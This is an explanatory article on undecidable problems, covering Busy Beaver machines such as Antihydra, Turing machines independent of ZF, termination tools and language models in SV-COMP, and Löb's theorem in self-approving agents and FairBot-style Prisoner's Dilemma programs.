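The number goes through 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90, and the counter through 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The counter can reach −1 only once more than twice as many odd numbers as even numbers have come up.

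The machine stores the counter on its tape as a block of 1s. A second block, whose length is 4 less than the number, grows by about half in each round. When that length is even, the machine adds two 1s to the first block. When it is odd, the machine removes one. If the first block is already empty, the removal fails, which corresponds to the counter falling from 0 to −1. The machine then reads a 0 instead of a 1 and halts because its table has no instruction for this case.

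Nobody has found a pattern in the order of the odd and even numbers. If each were as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, the counter would be a random walk that goes up 2 or down 1 with equal probability. Let q be the chance that the walk ever gets one below its present level. There are two ways for this to happen:

- With probability 1/2, the first step goes down, and the walk is there already.
- With probability 1/2, the first step goes up 2. The walk then has to fall three levels. It falls one level at a time, and each fall has probability q, so the chance is q³.

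So q = 1/2 + q³/2. The solutions between 0 and 1 are q = 1 and q = (√5 − 1)/2, which is about 0.618. The walk rises by half a unit per step on average, so it has some chance of never falling below its starting level, which rules out q = 1.

From a counter value of a, the walk has to fall a + 1 levels to reach −1, which happens with probability 0.618^(a + 1). After the number 90 the counter is at 11, and the chance is 0.3%. With the counter at 100, it would be about 8 × 10^−22. People have run the rule for 2^38 (about 275 billion) rounds, after which the counter is above 2^37. The chance of halting from there is less than 3 × 10^−28,723,042,565. Busy Beaver researchers call such conclusions "probviously" true, using John Conway's blend of "probabilistic" and "obviously".

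This argument also presumes independence, and it isn't a proof, because the starting number 8, rather than chance, determines whether each later number is odd or even. To halt now, the machine would need a stretch of more than 137 billion rounds in which over two-thirds of the numbers were odd. No known theorem rules that out. The order of odd and even numbers depends on where powers of 3/2, multiplied by a certain constant, fall between whole numbers. Kurt Mahler asked a closely related question decades ago, and it is still open.

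An agent that has to bet on Antihydra should bet that it runs forever, but it shouldn't take 10^−28,723,042,565 as its probability of being wrong. Like the estimate for twin primes, this figure leaves out the chance of an unnoticed pattern. That chance may be small, but it is vastly larger than the calculated probability. Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad probabilistic models can predict with certainty that a machine halts even when somebody has proved that it doesn't.

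### Other machines with the same difficulty

Blanchard and colleagues use the name Cryptid for a machine like Antihydra, whose halting depends on a mathematical problem that they believe to be hard. By August 2026, researchers had recognised 18 Cryptids with six states. Most apply different arithmetic to a number depending on its remainder, as in the Collatz conjecture. *Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition* (2013) had already observed that record-setting machines usually behave this way.

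For nearly all these machines, heuristic arguments give a probability close to 1 either that the machine halts or that it doesn't. The exception is a machine with an estimated 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of falling into a loop. An agent can't treat the more likely answer as settled in this case, because that answer has an estimated 2/5 chance of being wrong.

*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah et al., 2026) describes an AI system, built on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, that has also found candidate Cryptids. The system runs a holdout, searches for repeating patterns on the tape, proposes a rule that summarises many steps, and then tries to prove the rule in Lean. For eleven six-state machines with no previously published analysis, it proved that the machine halts exactly when a short Collatz-like calculation reaches a certain result. These proofs do not settle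 whether the machines halt. Dos Santos and colleagues call the eleven machines Cryptids only provisionally, because bbchallenge also requires the resulting problem to be difficult.

The standard axioms may be unable to settle some of these problems. Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can answer every question in a broad family of Collatz-like problems, but this shows nothing about Antihydra or any other single machine. Dos Santos and colleagues describe as speculative the idea that six-state Cryptids lie close to the limits of ZFC.

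### Machines that ZF cannot settle

Mathematicians can prove that the axioms of set theory do not settle whether certain larger machines halt. These results are usually stated for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but they also hold for ZFC because the two theories prove that exactly the same machines run forever.

The basic design is the program described earlier, which lists theorems and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove that this program runs forever. The aim is to fit such a program into as few states as possible.

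*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented a machine with 7,910 states that tests a combinatorial statement by Harvey Friedman. Friedman has not published the proof that his statement is independent. As Aaronson explained in *Three announcements*, the argument also needed an extra axiom about very large infinite sets. Within weeks, Stefan O'Rear removed both problems by writing a program that searches directly for a contradiction in set theory instead.

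BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the later records. A selection shows how quickly they have fallen:

| States | Date | Discoverer | Known machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | None |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | None |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | None |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | None |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | None |
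| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT | Rocq, written with Claude |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | Rocq, written with GPT and Claude |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq, written with Claude |

Some of the savings come from the mathematics. Wade's machine, for instance, leaves out ZF's axiom of regularity. If ZF contains a contradiction, so does ZF without that axiom, and searching the smaller theory is enough.

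The machine-checked proofs matter because nobody can tell what a 215-state table does by reading it. A mistake in one entry could produce a machine that loops for a trivial reason, and ZF can easily prove that such a machine never halts. The machines with 432 and 335 states might contain a mistake like this, although nobody has reported one.

A machine of this kind also limits what ZF can prove about the Busy Beaver function. Suppose ZF proved that BB(215) equals some number b. Then one could prove in ZF that the 215-state machine never halts, by simulating it for b steps and checking that it had not halted. That would be a proof of ZF's own consistency, so if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(215). The value of BB(5) has been proved using only methods available in ZF, so the smallest n for which ZF leaves BB(n) undetermined is between 6 and 215.

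The true value may be near the bottom of this range, though the following figures are all guesses. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(20) and that PA cannot prove the value of BB(10). He later suggested that the value might already be unprovable in ZFC at 7, 8 or 9 states, and a reader of his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* asked why he did not say 6.

The upper end of the range gives little information about how often an agent would meet such a machine by chance. There are about 10^1262 tables with 215 states, and people worked for a decade to construct this one. Nobody knows how many others share its property.

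### Counting open problems

Many famous conjectures can also be turned into small machines. A 25-state machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halt if it finds one, so any proof of the value of BB(25) would also settle the conjecture. Fifteen states are enough for Paul Erdős's conjecture that every power of 2 above 256 contains the digit 2 in base 3.

These machines can move from one category to another. A 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so Alpöge's proof implies that it runs forever.

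Nobody can list every question mathematicians might ask, the way one can list every six-state machine. Thomas Bloom's website Erdős Problems comes close to such a list for one person, cataloguing more than a thousand problems that Erdős posed. It has separate labels for problems that have been proved independent and those that have been reduced to a finite computation.

In 1964, Erdős proved an independence result about families of analytic functions (functions given locally by power series). He showed that a family whose members take only countably many different values at each point must be countable if the continuum hypothesis is false, but need not be if it is true, so ZFC cannot settle whether every such family is countable. Erdős also conjectured that whenever n is greater than 4, the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n is divisible by the square of a prime. András Sárközy reduced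 this to a finite problem in 1985 by proving that there are at most finitely many exceptions, and Andrew Granville and Olivier Ramaré proved in 1996 that there are none.

The share of problems under each label in such a catalogue is not a fair estimate of how common independence is. Erdős chose questions he found interesting and thought people could make progress on, and many of them concern finite objects or whole numbers. The problems that remain open are also the harder ones. More effort or better tools can change the totals without any change in the mathematics, as the six-state list shows.

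Some open problems may also be independent without anyone having recognised it. Cohen's method for the continuum hypothesis constructs alternative universes of sets, but the same statements about whole numbers are true in all of them. The method can therefore show that a question about infinite sets is independent, but not that Goldbach's conjecture is. Most known examples concern infinite sets partly because mathematicians have a general method for finding them there.

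It is particularly hard to show that ZF cannot settle whether a given Turing machine halts. "Antihydra never halts" is a Π1 sentence, so it must be true if it is independent of ZF. A proof of its independence would therefore also prove that Antihydra never halts. Such a proof would need assumptions beyond ZF. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that ZF cannot prove some sentence also proves that ZF is consistent, which ZF cannot do if it is consistent. As far as anyone has shown, the number of six-state machines that ZF cannot settle could be anything from 0 to 1,303.

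## How software tools work on undecidable problems

Busy Beaver researchers try to determine whether each machine of a given size halts. Engineers have an easier task, because people write most programs to stop, and a tool that can't reach a verdict may answer "unknown". Termination, the property closest to the halting problem, means that a program halts on every possible input. The claim that a program terminates has the same Π2 form as the Collatz conjecture, since for every input there must be some number of steps after which the program stops. No algorithm can decide termination for all programs, but tools decide it for many programs that people write.

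### Four ways to get an answer

One way to handle an undecidable problem is to let the tool answer "unknown" when it can't reach a verdict. A sound tool never gives a wrong verdict. A tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless, so developers try to make that answer rare.

Many tools also over-approximate, meaning they analyse a simpler program that can do everything the original can, and possibly more. If the simpler program always stops, so does the original. Suppose a loop repeats while x is above 0, and each pass subtracts y² + 1 from x. The loop ends because a square is never negative, so x falls by at least 1 on every pass. But a tool that can't reason about multiplication may treat y² as any integer, including −5, which would make x go up, so it answers "unknown".

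Over-approximation can't show that a program runs forever, because the endless run might exist only in the simplified version. A tool needs to find an endless run of the original program, such as one that keeps returning to the same state.

A third approach is to restrict the language so that every program halts. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) notes that the theorem provers Lean, Rocq and ACL2 accept a logical function only with a proof that it terminates. Otherwise a user could define f(n) as f(n) + 1, which never finishes computing, and then derive 0 = 1 from the definition.

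The restriction excludes some programs that do halt. Suppose every program in a language halts, and we number the programs. The procedure "run program n on input n and add 1" always halts, but its answer differs from that of program n on input n for every n, so no program in the language can carry it out. In everyday use, the bigger drawback is that programmers must supply a termination proof whenever the prover can't find one.

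Finally, an engineer can set a time limit and stop any program that exceeds it. Whether a program halts within N steps is decidable, and often that is all the engineer needs to know. For instance, a web browser can safely abandon a slow script. A time limit is less useful if stopping the program halfway would do damage.

### A termination proof with a ranking function

Tools still prove termination with a method Turing proposed in 1949, thirteen years after his paper on undecidability. The method requires a ranking function, a quantity that stays a non-negative whole number while a loop runs and falls at every step. Such a quantity can't fall forever, so the loop must end.

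Medley and Manolios give an example with two whole numbers, x and y, either of which may be negative. As long as x is at least 0, the program adds y to x and then subtracts 1 from y. Neither number works as a ranking function by itself, because x rises while y is positive, and y has no lower limit. They use m = (y + 1)² + 2x instead:

1. The loop runs only when x is at least 0, so m is then at least 0 too.
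2. Multiplied out, m is y² + 2y + 1 + 2x.
3. One step replaces x with x + y and y with y − 1. The new value of m is y² + 2(x + y), or y² + 2y + 2x.
4. This is exactly 1 less than the old value, so the loop must end.

If x starts at 3 and y at 2, m starts at 15, so the loop can run at most 16 times. It runs seven times, as x takes the values 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 0.

Checking this proof takes a few lines of algebra, but finding the formula is harder. A tool that tries only formulas of the form ax + by + c will never find a ranking function for this loop, because no formula of that form works. A tool that can divide the run into phases doesn't need the square, because it can prove that y falls until it is negative and that x falls from then on.

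Some loops always end even though they have no ranking function with whole-number values. Suppose a loop runs while x and y are both positive, and on each pass the user chooses either to lower y by 1, or to lower x by 1 and replace y with any whole number. The user can choose a y larger than any limit set in advance, so no number computed from the starting values of x and y can bound the number of passes. A tool can still prove that the loop ends. It orders the pairs (x, y) like words in a dictionary, comparing x first and y only when the values of x are equal. Every pass moves to an earlier pair, and a sequence of pairs of positive whole numbers cannot keep moving earlier forever.

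### The 2026 competition

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) compares tools every year on a public collection of programs. In 2026, its main termination category had 2,146 tasks, all of them C programs (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. The official results list 1,346 of the programs as terminating and 800 as able to run forever (SV-COMP, 2026).

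A tool that reports that a program can run forever must supply a witness, which is a description of an endless run that a separate program can check. A verdict of "terminates" counts as correct if it matches the verdict recorded with the task, even without a confirmed witness.

| Tool | Correct and accepted | Correct, but witness not confirmed | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 1,780 (82.9%) | 162 | 1 | 203 (9.5%) |
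| UAutomizer | 1,558 (72.6%) | 5 | 0 | 583 (27.2%) |
| AProVE | 1,011 (47.1%) | 42 | 0 | 1,093 (50.9%) |

These are the three highest-scoring tools. The remainder covers answers of "unknown", runs that exceeded a limit, crashes, and verdicts with an unusable witness. Beyer and Strejček don't give separate figures for these outcomes.

PROTON's one mistake was claiming that a terminating program could run forever. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) reports that PROTON first searches for a recurring loop state, which would prove non-termination. If it finds none, it uses "high-confidence" checks for termination, so some of its "terminates" verdicts may rest on strong evidence rather than proof. Even UAutomizer, which is meant to be sound, gave ten wrong verdicts in 36,402 tasks when it won the overall competition for C programs.

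In theory, termination is harder than checking whether a program can reach a particular error. A single run can show that an error is reachable, so that claim is Σ1, while termination concerns every input. Yet the top-scoring tool for reachability solved only 56% of its 14,375 tasks, while PROTON solved 83% of its termination tasks. These percentages depend on which programs people contributed, so they don't show that termination is easier in general, but they do show that a problem's place in the arithmetical hierarchy is a poor guide to how often a tool will succeed.

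### Why tools fail

In the competition, PROTON used an average of about 45 seconds of processor time on the tasks it solved, and UAutomizer about 40. Both averages are far below the 900-second limit, so raising the limit somewhat would probably leave most of the failed tasks unsolved. However, some successes may have taken much longer than average, and these figures don't measure memory use.

Failures also depend heavily on the tool. In a separate category, SV-COMP tested termination on 32 programs that use uthash, a C library for hash tables. PROTON solved 27 of them and UAutomizer none. On 215 Linux device drivers, UAutomizer scored 201 of 257 possible points and PROTON 37. If one tool can determine whether a program terminates, another tool's failure on it must come from that tool's methods or resources.

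A common obstacle is a missing loop invariant, a fact that holds before a loop starts and still holds after every pass. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes three checks for a proposed invariant: it must be true at the start, each pass must preserve it, and, together with the loop's exit condition, it must imply the desired conclusion.

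In the paper's example, a counter j increases until it exceeds m, and the program must end with a between −m and m. A language model correctly proposed that a always lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, and also that j is at least 1 and m is positive. These invariants are not enough, because they allow j to be any number greater than m at the end, such as a million when m is 5. Adding "j is at most m + 1" forces j to equal m + 1 at the end, which puts a between −m and m. One missing inequality can therefore make a tool return "unknown" for a provable program. This example is about the program's final result, but termination proofs often need invariants too, to show that a ranking function can't go below 0.

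Neither Beyer and Strejček nor Sultan and colleagues trace any failure to an independent sentence. For many C programs, independence can't be the cause. C's integers have a fixed width, so a program with a fixed number of variables, no recursion and no dynamically allocated memory has only finitely many states. A long enough search would settle whether such a program can run forever, so an answer of "unknown" means that the question was intractable for that tool.

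The competition's tasks are also unlikely to involve independent sentences, because each comes with an expected verdict. Somebody must already have worked out whether the program terminates, usually by an argument that ordinary mathematics can reproduce. Nobody knows the verdict for a program that tests the Collatz conjecture on numbers of unlimited size. The organisers could assign a verdict to the 215-state machine that ZF can't settle only if they assumed that ZF is consistent. The competition's failure rate therefore measures how often tools fail on questions that people have answered, and can't be used to estimate how often engineers meet independent sentences elsewhere.

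### When "unknown" is the better answer

The competition's scoring makes each task a decision under uncertainty. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 32, and "unknown" earns 0. If the tool's probability that the program terminates is p, answering "terminates" has an expected score of 2p − 32(1 − p), or 34p − 32. This is positive only when p is above 32/34, about 94.1%. At 90%, answering "terminates" would lose 1.4 points on average, so the tool should answer "unknown" even though the program very probably terminates.

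A correct verdict of "can run forever" earns 1 point if a validator confirms the witness, and a wrong one loses 16. If every correct verdict comes with a valid witness, the break-even confidence is 16/17, or 94.1%. If a correct verdict has a 41% chance of coming with a valid witness, the break-even confidence rises to 16/16.41, or 97.5%.

Suppose a tool answers "terminates" for 100 programs and is right about 97 of them. Under these rules, it earns 194 points for the correct answers and loses 96 for the three wrong ones, for a total of 98. A sound tool that proves termination for only 50 of the programs and answers "unknown" for the rest scores slightly higher, with 100 points.

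The total score also gives each subcategory equal weight, though one contains 34 tasks and another 1,630. A single wrong "terminates" therefore lowers the final score by about 505 points in the small subcategory and about 10 in the large one. The break-even probability is still 94.1% in both, because the weighting multiplies gains and losses within a subcategory by the same factor.

An engineer can replace these numbers with the actual gains and losses. If a correct "terminates" gains g and a wrong one loses L, the threshold is L/(L + g). L may be so small that a good guess is enough when another program will restart anything that hangs, but if a hang could injure someone, the threshold may be so close to 1 that only a proof is enough.

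### Language models as termination testers

Sultan and colleagues gave language models the 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 competition. Each model read a program and answered whether it terminates, giving a witness if it judged that the program does not. The researchers collected 20 answers per program. To simulate voting, they drew 10 of the 20 at random, ignored any "unknown", and accepted a verdict only if the remaining votes all agreed. Disagreement counted as "unknown". They repeated the draw 100 times and averaged the scores.

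| Model | Score with voting | "Unknown" with voting | Correct non-termination verdicts with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 8% | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 22% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 23% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 30% | 27.3% |

With these scores, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in 2025, behind PROTON and ahead of UAutomizer. CWM, a Meta model trained on how programs run, would have come just behind UAutomizer. The scores aren't comparable with those from 2026, when the tasks were different.

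Voting helped the weaker models most. Without it, Qwen3-32B scored 225 and GPT-4o scored −5,145. A model that often changes its answer is probably less than 94.1% confident in it, so answering "unknown" instead avoids many heavy penalties. Voting doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time.

The witnesses were much worse than the verdicts. Formatting caused none of GPT-5's failures and 5% of Claude's. Most of the rejected witnesses were well-formed but did not describe a real endless run. Sultan and colleagues used only one validator where the competition uses several, so 41% may be a little low. They also tried a simpler format on 40 short programs, asking for a formula that describes the inputs on which the program runs forever. Claude's first attempt was right 87% of the time in this format and 80% of the time in the competition's format on the same programs. Both figures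 are about twice its rate on the full collection, which suggests that the length and complexity of the programs matter more than the format. Verdicts also got worse as programs got longer, and programs with several threads accounted for most of GPT-5's errors.

The high scores don't show that the models can prove termination, because each correct "terminates" earns 2 points without any supporting argument. About 66% of the 2,328 programs terminate, so these answers account for nearly 80% of the available points before weighting by subcategory. Medley and Manolios raise this objection, and add that time limits and hardware would probably have caused trouble if the models had entered the actual competition.

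Sultan and colleagues also point out that the tasks are public, so a model might have memorised some of the answers during training. They think this is unlikely, partly because weaker models did badly and few witnesses were valid. The lack of valid witnesses is weak evidence, because a model that remembered a verdict without understanding the reason for it would also produce correct verdicts with invalid witnesses. Their test with the new format is better evidence, because those answers were not available online, but it covered only 40 short programs.

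### Pairing guesses with a sound checker

If a sound checker has to approve every proof, a wrong guess wastes time but never leads to a wrong verdict. The 94.1% threshold then no longer applies to the guess. A suggestion with a 10% chance of being right is worth testing if the test is quick enough.

Medley and Manolios had two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, propose ranking functions to the theorem prover ACL2s. The prover first checks that the proposal is a properly written function, then tries to prove that its value falls at every step. If the proof fails, ACL2s searches for a counterexample and sends it to the model. If it finds none, it sends details of the failed proof instead. The cycle repeats until the proof succeeds or the model runs out of time or space.

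The models often failed on simple combinations of functions that they could handle one at a time. The researchers therefore let ACL2s divide each function into loops and asked the model only about the loops that the prover couldn't settle. In one example, a function on whole numbers has two rules:

- If x is above 0 and below y, multiply x by 3 and y by 2.
- If x is above y, add 1 to y.

ACL2s assumes that the rules can follow each other in any order unless it can prove otherwise. It can prove that the first rule never follows the second, because adding 1 to y can't make y larger than x. The program therefore can't alternate between the rules forever, so each rule needs only its own termination proof. The prover can find that proof for the second rule but not for the first.

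The model must still find a ranking function. Each use of the first rule cuts the ratio of y to x by a third. Starting from x = 1 and y = 10, the rule gives the pairs (3, 20), (9, 40), (27, 80), (81, 160), (243, 320) and (729, 640), at which point x is no longer below y. A suitable ranking function is the number of such cuts needed to bring the ratio to 1 or less.

The combined system solved 39% more problems than the better model alone, and more than three times as many as ACL2s's built-in analysis. The test problems included newly generated functions to guard against memorisation. Many of the remaining failures came from unbalanced parentheses, misused built-in functions, or gpt-oss-120b repeating itself until it had no room left. In one case, that model tried the constants 3121, 3122 and 3123 in turn in a formula that kept failing for the same reason.

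A model can also propose an upper limit on how many times a loop will run, such as the 16 passes in the earlier example. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a system called LIFT that works this way. If its sound checker rejects a limit or can't verify it, LIFT analyses the failure and prompts the model for another. LIFT proved termination for 152 of 171 public test programs (89%), more than any other tool in the paper's comparison. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) describes a similar method, in which models propose ranking functions and a symbolic verifier checks them.

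Adding a checker doesn't always make a language model better than conventional tools. Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) tested the related task of writing a program that meets a formal specification in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*. They ran a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly until a verifier accepted its answer or time ran out. In all four areas, the best conventional tool solved more problems than the model and verifier together. GPT-5, with one attempt per problem, at best roughly matched the conventional tools and was slower in every area, although it ran on much more powerful hardware.

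## Agents that reason about proofs concerning themselves and each other

A program that runs its own proof search can defeat the tools that check whether programs halt, though nobody wrote the programs in the termination competition to do this. Suppose a program searches through every proof in PA for one showing that the program itself never halts, and halts as soon as it finds one. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and halt. The record of that run would give a PA proof that the program halts, so PA would contradict itself. Therefore, if PA is consistent, the program runs forever and PA cannot prove that it does. The same construction works for any stronger set of axioms that an algorithm can list, provided the axioms are consistent.

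Agents that reason about themselves and each other give the best reason to doubt that undecidable statements are rare. An agent that has to predict its own later behaviour, or the behaviour of another agent that is trying to predict it, can run into self-reference even if nobody set out to create it. Surveys of small Turing machines and ordinary software miss these cases because they count programs that have nothing to do with whoever examines them.

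*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that has to choose between two moves, "cooperate" and "defect". It searches all proofs of up to k symbols for one showing that it will defect. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Finding a proof would make the proof's conclusion false, so if the axioms prove only truths, the search fails and the program defects. "This program defects" is therefore true but has no proof of up to k symbols. An observer with a larger budget can still settle the question by following the finite search to its end. An agent with a limited budget can therefore always meet statements it cannot settle within that budget, even if none of them is independent of its axioms.

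### Löb's theorem

Most results about such agents rest on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, proves "if p is provable in T, then p", then T also proves p.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if PA proves X, then X" only when it also proves X. For example, PA can prove "if PA proves the twin prime conjecture, then there are infinitely many twin primes" only if it can prove the conjecture itself. This is surprising because the conditional seems harmless.

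The argument uses a sentence that mentions its own provability:

1. Assume that PA proves "if p is provable, then p".
2. Use Gödel's methods to write a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then p".
3. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then p" is provable too. So is "S is provable", because PA can check a finite proof. Together these give a proof of p. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then p is provable".
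4. Combining this with the assumption in step 1, PA proves "if S is provable, then p".
5. That sentence is equivalent to S, so PA proves S.
6. PA can check this proof and so proves "S is provable". With step 4, this gives p.

If p is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, "if p is provable, then p" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem implies that PA can prove its own consistency only if it proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

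### Approving a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined how an agent that acts only on proofs could replace itself with a better version. LessWrong's *tiling agents* defines a tiling agent as one that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam. It opens a gate only after proving, from PA and a description of the dam, that opening it will not cause a flood. It designs a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. Before switching the successor on, the agent has to prove that the successor will not cause a flood either.

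The agent can read the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor opens a gate only when there is a proof that doing so is safe. To conclude that an opening is safe, the agent must also prove that if there is a proof that the opening is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for openings that it can already prove safe. It would have to do the successor's work in advance, without yet knowing what conditions the successor will face. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, a set of lecture notes, calls this the Löbian obstacle.

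An engineer who trusts the axioms would approve the successor. The agent can be given some of that trust through an extra axiom that the successor's axioms are consistent. "No flood ever follows" can be written as a Π1 sentence, and a consistent theory of this kind proves only true Π1 sentences, so the agent can now approve the successor. However, the successor has one axiom fewer than the agent. An agent that starts with 100 such axioms can approve a line of 100 generations, each with weaker axioms than the one before, and the final one cannot approve another like itself.

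Another repair limits the length of the proofs that the successor may act on. For any statement p and number N, PA can prove "if p has a proof of up to N symbols, then p". If there is such a proof, PA proves p. If there isn't, PA can prove that by ruling out every string of up to N symbols, but that check is far too long to carry out. To trust every proof of up to N symbols, the agent also has to know that none of them ends in a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues cite a result of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that proving there is no such contradiction takes at least N^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. They say nobody knows whether about N symbols are enough. If they aren't, each agent has to be able to use longer proofs than the successor it approves, even though the purpose of building a successor was to get a more capable agent.

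### Trust without certainty

Logical inductors, the betting markets over sentences, trust their own later judgement in a weaker sense. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an inductor learns to treat its future prices as better informed than today's. For example, its probability today for a sentence A should be at least about 0.9, given only that its price for A will be above 0.9 on some much later day. If that probability stayed lower, a trader could profit by buying shares that depend on the later price being high and selling them when that day came.

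The inductor only has to expect its later beliefs to be right about as often as their prices suggest, which Löb's theorem does not rule out. It doesn't have to prove that all of them are true. Like the inductor's other guarantees, this one holds only in the long run, so it doesn't show that a particular successor can be trusted when the agent switches it on. It also covers only later runs of the same algorithm, so an agent needs other evidence to trust a successor that reasons differently.

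### FairBot

Löb's theorem prevents the dam agent from trusting its successor, but in another setting it helps two agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

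The prediction changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. One simple program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so adding a comment to one of two copies makes both defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot. It cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

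When two copies play, each seems to be waiting for the other to move first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them either expected both to defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that they cooperate. Let A be "the first copy cooperates" and B be "the second copy cooperates".

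1. If A is provable, the second copy finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true. PA can prove both of these facts from the programs' code.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true. PA therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each copy finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

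The argument also applies to FairBots with different code. They cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages, and some cooperate even when they use different axioms.

A more generous rule can lead to a worse result. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The same three steps, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", show that two CupodBots defect against each other.

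Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot for their proof system, which is PA plus an axiom that names the two moves. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in FairBot's code turns it into CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof about the two programs into another proof of the same length, so they must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. If both programs have the same budget, however large, FairBot cannot find a proof within it that CupodBot cooperates, even though this is true.

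### Proving that a search will fail

FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get a payoff of 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search will fail. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot's proof requires the assumption that PA is consistent. PrudentBot therefore makes this check in a stronger theory that has the consistency of PA as an axiom. If it used PA for both checks, it could no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

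Here an independent sentence affects a decision in a single game. This is a counterexample to Mennen's argument that agents need to consider only resolvable questions, but only for an idealised agent, since PrudentBot searches through proofs of unlimited length. If the programs have budgets, the question becomes whether a search through proofs of up to k symbols will fail, and PA can always settle that.

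The proof may nevertheless be too long for the budget. Duclaux and colleagues show that if PrudentBot has a budget of k symbols for each check, whether it cooperates with FairBot, or with a copy of itself, depends on the length of the proof that FairBot's or the copy's search fails. Both players cooperate if that proof fits into the budget and defect otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues can't say which happens, because a proof that fitted would also yield a proof, of about k symbols, that the theory has no contradiction of about k symbols, and nobody knows whether such a short consistency proof exists.

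Duclaux and colleagues checked all 78 pairings of 12 such programs in Lean and determined the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on this kind of question about proof length. One of the nine pairs FairBot with a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. The program recognises CupodBot by searching for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. A reader of its code can see that it will cooperate with FairBot, but FairBot has to prove that the search fails.

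### How long the search must be

The original FairBot may search forever for a proof. Critch considers a version that looks only at proofs of up to k characters, and proves a bounded form of Löb's theorem for it. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with budget k cooperate". Suppose PA proves the single statement that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of up to f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For FairBot, f(k) = k.

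The proof follows the six steps of Löb's argument while counting characters. Most of the text is the same for every k. The parts that mention k grow only slowly, since k has about log₂ k binary digits. The argument also has to move from "there is a proof" to "PA can prove that there is a proof", which makes the proof longer. Critch expected that in a well-designed system the increase would be roughly proportional to the original length.

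Duclaux and colleagues prove a much weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough. Even the 16th power of log₂ k is eventually smaller than k. If we ignore all the constants, this happens only when k passes about 3 × 10^32, though the actual threshold could be far lower.

Below the threshold, the FairBots don't find the proof, and both defect. If k is small enough, FairBot defects even against a program that always cooperates, because it can't complete the short proof that this program cooperates. A failed search can therefore mean either that the opponent is hostile or that FairBot's own budget is too small.

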